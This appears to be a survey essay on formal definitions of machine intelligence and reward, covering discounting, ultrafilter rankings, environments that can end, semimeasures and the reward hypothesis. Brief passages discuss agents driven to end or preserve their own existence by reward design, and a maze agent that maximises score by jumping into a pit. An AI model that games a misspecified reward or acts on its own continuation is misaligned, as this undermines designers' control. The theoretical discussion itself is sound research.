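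We could also rank one agent above another if its discounted score is higher for every γ close enough to 1, which is the idea behind Blackwell optimality. This ranks the 1% agent above the 99% agent, and the agent that behaves perfectly for a million actions above both. It doesn't need a fixed γ or an ultrafilter, but it would leave some pairs of agents unranked. I think this is a better solution for the Garden of Eden than hyperreal scores.

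### Can real numbers represent every goal?

Alexander and Pedersen attribute the tie to the coarseness of the real numbers. Alexander had already used a related argument in *The Archimedean trap* (2020) to conclude that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence.

The argument relies on the *Archimedean property* of the real numbers: any positive number, added to itself enough times, exceeds any given limit. Suppose there is an endless series of outcomes, each significantly better than the one before, and another outcome significantly better than all of them. If every significant improvement has to add at least 0.01 to the reward, the rewards in the series grow without limit, so no real number is large enough to be the reward for that other outcome.

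One of Alexander's examples is an agent that writes mathematical theories and gets more reward for stronger ones. One series of theories starts with ordinary arithmetic, and each new theory adds the statement that the previous one is consistent. Another theory adds to arithmetic the statement that all the theories in the series are consistent together. Logicians consider this theory significantly stronger than every theory in the series.

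This argument needs the fixed minimum improvement. Without it, the outcomes in the series could have rewards of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the last outcome could have a reward of 1. Alexander notes that these rewards are in the correct order, but the gaps between them have to shrink towards 0.

Alexander uses an environment with two buttons to show that large finite rewards cannot always replace infinite ones. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th press, and so on at each power of 2, and otherwise nothing. The agent should always press blue, however long the wait. If we replace the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the agent should eventually switch to red. After blue press 1,048,576, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and pressing red that many times earns more. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the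 agent should switch much sooner, after the 1,024th blue press.

A designer could fix this by making the blue rewards grow with the waiting times. Alexander objects that this builds the right behaviour into the rewards, which is possible only because the environment is so simple.

This isn't a convincing argument against a training method. It shows that some goals can't be written exactly as real-valued rewards, but an agent can learn skills from finite rewards in some tasks and then use them in others. An agent could be good at writing mathematical theories even if its training rewards never exactly matched the theories' strength. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) also note in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that ordinary rewards may be enough for a specific task when the environment is known and fixed.

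Shakerinava and colleagues describe a case where using a single number is a more serious limitation. Suppose a designer considers any chance of an unsafe outcome worse than any safe result. If the unsafe outcome has a reward of −1,000,000 and a success has a reward of 1, an agent maximizing expected reward should accept a one-in-ten-million risk of the unsafe outcome to achieve a success. With any finite penalty, some risks are still small enough to accept. They prove that such preferences need two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward if the agent does. The second number matters only when the first is equal. With suitable discounting and finitely many states, one policy is still best from every starting state, so an agent can in principle be trained for such a goal. They caution that goals without any trade-offs may be uncommon and that the algorithms remain difficult.

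The argument is stronger against using scores to measure how much agents differ in ability. Alexander thinks there could plausibly be an endless series of systems, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another system significantly more intelligent than all of them. The scores of the systems in the series would have to bunch together on any real-valued scale. On the scale that Genewein and colleagues use, a tiny difference in score near the top could therefore correspond to a large difference in ability, though the scores could still rank the systems correctly.

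In the Garden of Eden, the order between the agents disappears because their rewards are totaled over an endless life before the agents are compared. The use of real numbers doesn't cause this, since the discounted scores of 0.84 and 0.05 are also real numbers, and they differ.

### Letting environments vote

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* compares two agents directly instead of assigning them scores. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns the higher total reward in it, or for a tie. An ultrafilter, this time with environments as the voters, determines the result.

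This method doesn't need to weight environments by complexity. It also ignores the size of each win, so multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 doesn't change its vote, and there is no need to compare reward scales.

The reason for using an ultrafilter comes from election theory. Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more candidates. It requires that a unanimous preference always wins, and that the result between two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two. With finitely many voters, only a dictatorship meets both conditions. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that with infinitely many voters, other rules also meet them, and each corresponds to a free ultrafilter.

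A dictator would be a single environment that decides every comparison, and *Intelligence via ultrafilters* shows why this would be a poor test. If agents and environments are deterministic, we can record any agent's actions in that environment and build a second agent that replays them. The second agent ignores everything it observes but gets the same result.

Nobody can write down a free ultrafilter, so the method can compare two real systems only if one of them wins in all but finitely many of the environments. If each agent wins in infinitely many environments, some free ultrafilters rank one agent higher and some rank the other higher, so the choice of ultrafilter is at least as arbitrary as a choice of weights. The method also doesn't measure how far apart the agents are.

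*Intelligence via ultrafilters* treats this freedom as an advantage for discounting. It argues that a discount involves many arbitrary decisions with no known connection to intelligence, and that the choice of an ultrafilter can settle them all. For example, one could choose an ultrafilter that favours environments whose rewards shrink exponentially. But this only moves the decision about time into an object that nobody can inspect.

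In return, the method allows general theorems. Every comparison has exactly one result, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Another theorem covers teams that act as their first member if the first observation is an even number and as their second member if it is odd. If each member of one team beats the corresponding member of another, the first team wins. The team theorem can fail for averages. Suppose even and odd environments have equal weight and the agents earn the following rewards.

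| | Even | Odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member of team 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Second member of team 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Either member of team 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Team 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Team 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Team 1 has the better members but the lower average, because each member acts only where it is weak.

A second theorem about teams states that such a team always ties with one of its members. Suppose one specialist earns 1 in even environments and 0 in odd ones, and another does the reverse. Their team earns 1 everywhere. Either the even or the odd environments are decisive, so the team ties with the specialist that does well in those. Yet the team is never worse than that specialist and is better in infinitely many environments. The method thus has the same weakness as universal intelligence in the Garden of Eden, because it gives unequal agents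 equal ranks.

Other results compare an agent that stops trying once its total reward reaches some target with a version that keeps going. The agent that stops can't do better if rewards are never negative. But when rewards can be negative, it may do better by avoiding later losses, so the ranking depends on the evaluator's attitude to risk.

These theorems apply only to deterministic agents and environments, which excludes the 1% and 99% agents. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) extends the voting method to those that involve chance. In the Garden of Eden, the vote between the 1% agent and the 99% agent is still a tie, because both have an expected total of 0 there, so any difference in their ranking has to come from other environments.

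The same paper examines whether agents keep their ranks when converted from one version of reinforcement learning to another. It considers four versions, which differ in whether agents can act at random and whether environments can. A suitable conversion maps agents of the first version to agents of the second, and environments of the second to environments of the first, while preserving which agent does better. The paper proves that any such conversion preserves ultrafilter rankings, but that one exists for only 5 of the 12 ordered pairs of versions. No two versions can be converted in both directions.

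The proof that the other seven are impossible uses the Archimedean property again and assumes that all rewards are whole numbers. Randomly mixing two agents or environments in different proportions can produce an endless series of rising expected totals that all stay below another total. Without randomness, the totals are whole numbers, and an endless rising series of whole numbers eventually passes any limit. Alexander and Pedersen don't know whether the result still holds when rewards can be fractions.

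## An environment that may end: what a sum of rewards can express

An agent in the Garden of Eden can lose its reward, but its environment goes on forever. Suppose instead that an environment gives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle and has a button that ends the environment, after which the agent receives nothing. An agent that never presses the button has a value of 0.5 at any γ, while one that presses it immediately has a value of 0.

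If we subtract 1 from every reward, rewards run from −1 to 0 and the agent receives −0.5 per cycle. Never pressing the button is now worth −0.5. Pressing it at once is still worth 0, because the agent then receives no rewards. The table gives the values at γ = 0.95 and includes an agent that presses the button after 20 rewards.

| Agent | Original rewards | 1 subtracted | 1 subtracted, and −1 per cycle after the end |
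|---|---|---|---|
| Never presses | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Presses after 20 rewards | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.68 |
| Presses at once | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The subtraction reverses the whole ranking. In an environment that never ends, it would lower every agent's value by exactly 1 and leave the ranking unchanged, as in the last column, where the environment keeps giving a reward of −1 after the button is pressed. The choice of zero on the reward scale therefore implicitly determines how good or bad the score treats it as being for the environment to end.

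The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose the designer of a maze deducts 1 point per step to make an agent hurry. The exit is 30 steps away, a pit is one step away, and reaching either ends the game. The best-scoring agent jumps into the pit. Subtracting a constant from every reward is harmless when the agent can't influence the ending, as when γ stands for a fixed chance of surviving each cycle. All agents then have the same expected lifetime, so their expected scores all fall by the same amount.

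Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that an environment's ending is always equivalent to the agent entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to end it, as long as some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action as soon as it can. Martin et al. tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safety device, since a system would then shut itself down once it could. They add that such a system would also be dangerous and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to shut down.

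### Probabilities that add up to less than 1

AIXI, the agent with the highest universal intelligence, has to consider environments that may end, even if nobody designs one. Its prior covers all programs that could produce its observations and rewards, and some of these programs compute forever without sending the next signal. No algorithm can find and remove all of them. After a given history, a program might give probability 0.6 to one signal and 0.3 to another, and otherwise never produce anything. A *semimeasure* is an assignment of probabilities that allows such gaps. The missing 0.1 is the *semimeasure loss*. Meulemans and colleagues describe turning a semimeasure into ordinary probabilities by assigning the missing part to an extra symbol that stands for no output.

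Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that AIXI's estimate goes to 0 for the actions it takes, even if those actions are dangerous. Suppose an agent thinks its environment is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 1% chance of ending in each cycle, or safe, meaning it never ends. After surviving 100 cycles, the agent gives the dangerous version a probability of 27%, and after 500 cycles less than 1%. It can't observe its own death, so its experience can only make safety seem more likely. But if the environment really is dangerous, only about 0.7% of agents survive for 500 cycles, so few become this confident that they are safe. AIXI can also keep believing that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

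Even if the missing part means death, we still have to decide whether rewards collected before death count. Leike and Hutter show that an older definition of AIXI's value leaves them out. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a small reward, say 0.01, and then 0 forever. The older definition counts only histories that never end, so the first action has value 0 and AIXI chooses the second. A *recursive* definition, which adds each reward as the agent receives it, fixes this. Leike and Hutter also use it for their limit-computable approximation of AIXI.

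The missing probability can also represent ignorance. A program that stops producing signals has then failed to predict what comes next, but the environment continues. Wyeth and Hutter consider this reading at least as natural, and know of no strong argument that the missing probabilities tend to match real chances of death. One response is to rescale the remaining probabilities, so that 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. Another is to consider every way of distributing the missing 0.1.

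### Utilities over histories

Wyeth and Hutter needed to choose between these readings because they replaced AIXI's sum of rewards with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible history. If histories can end, the function has to cover finite histories too, so the designer must specify what ending is worth. For example, a history that ends in cycle 10 could have a higher or lower utility than any of its continuations. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each semimeasure corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, so the expected utility is an ordinary average.

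If the gaps mean ignorance, the average must be replaced, and Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*. For utilities of 0 or more, it adds up, over all levels b, the guaranteed probability that the utility is at least b under the semimeasure. Suppose that histories worth 1 have probability 0.6, histories worth 0.5 have probability 0.3, and the missing 0.1 could be worth anything from 0 upwards. The guaranteed probability is 0.9 for levels up to 0.5 and 0.6 for levels from 0.5 to 1, so the integral is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. The average would be the same if the missing 0.1 went to the worst possible histories, those worth 0. With no gaps, the Choquet integral equals the ordinary average.

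In another of their examples, the ranking of two agents depends on whether the gap means death or ignorance. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the environment ends before giving the reward. The reward in cycle t has the weight 2^(−t). An agent that always takes action 1 has a value of 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward in cycle t with probability 2^(−t), so if the gap means death, its value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. If the gap means ignorance, and 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst that can follow a gap is a reward of 1 in every cycle. The second agent's value is then 4/3, so it ranks above the first.

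Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards lowers the value back to 2/3, although the environment never gives a reward of 0. This is an instance of a theorem in the paper. If the set of possible rewards is finite, includes 0 and has no negative members, the Choquet integral of the discounted sum equals the usual recursive value. The two are equal because the worst continuation has reward 0 at every step, as death does.

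The Choquet integral also removes the problem with the button. After we subtract 1 from every reward, the worst possible continuation gives −1 per cycle instead of 0, so pressing the button is worth −1 and the ranking doesn't change. But ending then always counts as badly as receiving the worst possible reward, and someone has to specify which rewards are possible. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't justify such pessimism. An optimist could assume the best continuation with equal justification, and would press the button.

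Their result on computability depends on the same pessimism. Under suitable conditions on the utility function and the semimeasure, a program can approximate both the Choquet value and the best achievable value from below, with estimates that only rise. The estimates rise because the program finds that more histories continue as it runs longer, and a known continuation is never worse than the worst one. If gaps mean death and rewards can be negative, finding another continuation may lower the estimate, so the result fails in general. The practical gain is small because Leike and Hutter's approximation of AIXI needs only estimates that converge, whether they rise or fall on the way.

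### Which goals fit a sum of rewards?

A utility function over histories is more general than a discounted sum, but it isn't obvious how many useful goals need the extra generality. Sutton's reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards, implies that none do. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling and colleagues, works out exactly what this requires. The paper treats a goal as a preference between *lotteries*, which give each of several finite histories a probability. The first four of its five axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

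- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the goal prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, this stays true when a coin toss may replace either of them with the same third lottery C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
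- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step.

The first four axioms guarantee a utility function whose expected value matches the preferences. This is already enough for a sum of rewards if each reward can depend on the whole history, because the reward for a step can simply be the utility after it minus the utility before it. The fifth axiom is necessary for rewards that depend only on the latest observation and action. The theorem states that a goal satisfies all five axioms exactly when there are such rewards r and factors γ for which

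utility of a step followed by history h = r(step) + γ(step) × utility of h,

and the empty history has a utility of 0. A fixed γ is the special case in which every step has the same factor.

One possible goal in the Two Coins Game is to win as many coins as possible, with each coin worth 5% less for every round of delay. This goal satisfies all five axioms. If one continuation is worth 10 more than another, playing one more round before either continuation reduces the difference to 9.5, whatever happens in that round.

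One goal that violates the fifth axiom is to take different actions in two successive situations. After a first action of "up", the agent should choose "down", and after "down" it should choose "up". The first step therefore reverses the preference between the continuations, but the axiom allows a step only to weaken that preference or remove it. The goal is almost the same in Legg and Hutter's environment that rewards alternating, but rewards can express it there because the environment stores the agent's last action. In general, a measure whose environments can store the whole history doesn't need the fifth axiom.

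With a fixed γ, however, such an environment would also have to cancel the discount. At γ = 0.95, adding 0.01 to the return in cycle 100 requires a reward of about 1.7, above the limit of 1. Scaling all rewards down could bring the reward in cycle 100 within the limit, but not the reward in every later cycle. Legg and Hutter's undiscounted total avoids this problem, but it can't represent a utility that falls, since their rewards are never negative.

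Memory doesn't help with goals that violate independence. Suppose a courier firm wants the highest expected pay from policies with at most a 10% chance of an accident. A fast route pays 10 with a 20% chance of an accident, and a slow route pays 5 with none, so the firm prefers the slow route. Now suppose the delivery has a 50% chance of being cancelled, with no pay and no accident. The fast route then pays 5 on average with a 10% chance of an accident, and the slow route pays 2.5 on average, so the firm prefers the fast route. No expected sum of rewards reproduces both preferences.

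For the button, the theorem also implies that a goal that ranks histories of different lengths already determines where zero reward lies. We can multiply the theorem's rewards by a positive number without changing the ranking, but unlike with ordinary utilities, we can't also add a constant. A step with a reward of 0.5 is better than no step at all, but after subtracting 1 it is worse. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, instead allow both changes for rewards, as for utilities, and conclude that the exact numbers mean nothing apart from the preferences they represent.

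### Goods that can't be compared

Completeness has attracted the most philosophical criticism. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball in some respect, such as length, but it can't simply be greater. If an agent's goal involves such values, assigning one number to each history implies comparisons that the person who holds the goal would reject.

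Completeness allows indifference, but this doesn't answer the objection. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will prefer whichever one offers a small pay rise, whereas someone who can't compare a life in music with a life in law may still be unable to choose when one of them pays slightly more. If two histories have equal utilities, any improvement to one gives it the higher utility, so no utility function can represent the second person's preferences.

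*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* acknowledges this difference and makes the tradeoff explicit, using the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A designer can express more goals with three separate rewards than with one, but only by giving up at least one axiom. For example, we could call one taxi better than another only if it is at least as good on all three counts and better on at least one. This rule avoids weighing incomparable values against each other, but it leaves many pairs of taxis unranked. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* doesn't reject rewards either, but recommends that designers know what they give up when they write a goal as a reward, and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

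Abel and Ho list several alternatives and note that goals that are easier to compute with may express less. Rewards that depend only on the latest step suit dynamic programming. Goals with strict priorities, like the designer's absolute preference for safety discussed earlier, express more but don't fit the standard algorithms. This tradeoff matters much more for training an agent than for scoring one.

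### Intelligence metrics with general utilities

Vanessa Kosoy begins the forum post *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* by observing that Legg and Hutter's measure works just as well with any utility function over actions and observations. The agent's score is then its expected utility under a complexity-based prior. But Kosoy points out that this generalization reveals several problems or leaves them unsolved.

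One of them, which Kosoy calls *degeneracy*, comes from the added generality. If the utility is 1 for every history in which the agent always presses the first button and 0 for all others, a program that only presses that button gets a perfect score without learning anything. There is a utility function like this for any fixed behaviour. Rewards partly hide the problem, because the agent usually has to discover from its environment what earns them. Another problem is that some of the simulated environments would take too much computing for anyone to feasibly measure the score.

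The *efficiency* problem is that the measure ignores how much computing an agent needs. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, make the same complaint about earlier universal theories. Kosoy's solution, which the post credits to them, is to score programs instead of abstract policies. A program runs on a fixed machine that has to produce an action at regular intervals, and one can ask for the best program up to a given length. This deals with agents that would need a billion years per move, though finding the best program still seems uncomputable.

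The *duality* problem concerns the boundary between agent and environment. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment can stop sending signals, but it can't alter the rule π that chooses the agent's actions. A real program runs on a computer, which a falling anvil could destroy. Someone could also change a few lines of the program's code, which is neither death nor an ordinary bad outcome. Kosoy, building on Orseau and Ring, therefore treats the agent as part of the state of a universe, such as the contents of a computer's memory at a certain time, and lets the utility depend on the whole universe.

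The meaning of a program's score is then less clear. Suppose half of all possible universes are rich, with a utility of 1, and half are poor, with a utility of 0, and that program Q has no effect on either. If programmers write Q in 80% of rich universes and 20% of poor ones, the expected utility given that Q exists is 0.8, which credits Q with wealth it didn't create. We could instead imagine inserting Q into every universe, whatever happened before, which gives 0.5.

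But insertion fails when others have predicted the agent's behaviour. Suppose a predictor puts 100 in the first of two boxes only if it expects the agent to leave the second, which always contains 1. If we insert the program after the predictor has filled the boxes, taking both always earns 1 more than taking only the first, so the measure favours programs that take both. In practice the predictor would foresee this and leave the first box empty, so those programs would earn 1, while programs that take only the first box would earn 100.

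Kosoy proposes a third definition, which compares how well two time-limited predictors can estimate the utility when one is given the agent's program and the other has to infer it. This definition specifies when an agent is maximally intelligent but provides no sensible score for comparing agents, and Kosoy leaves open whether a maximally intelligent agent exists.

### Which changes does a measure need?

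Genewein and colleagues still use universal intelligence without any of these changes. The change with the strongest case is adding an explicit value for ending. This takes almost no work, since the designer only has to state what reward, if any, the agent is counted as receiving after the environment stops. Legg and Hutter's limits already imply an answer, because they rule out negative rewards, so ending can never be better than continuing.

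Pairing each environment with its dual, as Alexander and Hutter do, makes the button a reasonable test. Continuing pays 0.5 per cycle in one environment and −0.5 in the other. At γ = 0.95, an agent that never presses the button and one that presses it at once both average 0 over the pair. An agent that presses only if its first reward is negative averages about 0.24. Learning therefore improves the score, although the score still depends on the assumption that ending is worth exactly 0.

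General utility functions are harder to justify in a measure of ability. Environments with memory can already reward a very wide range of goals, and an agent that does well at all of them would probably cope with a goal that no sum of rewards expresses exactly. Letting the scorer choose any single utility function also introduces the degeneracy problem, which averaging over many goals reduces. General utility functions make more sense for an agent that has to pursue one particular goal, which is partly why Wyeth and Hutter study them.

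Comparing real systems requires limits on computing, and practical tests can impose them without changing the definition of value. The duality problem matters only if the agent's surroundings can damage or rewrite it. A program taking the AIQ test faces no such risk, but a robot in a factory does. A score that assumes a robot's program can never change will overrate a robot that doesn't protect its computer.
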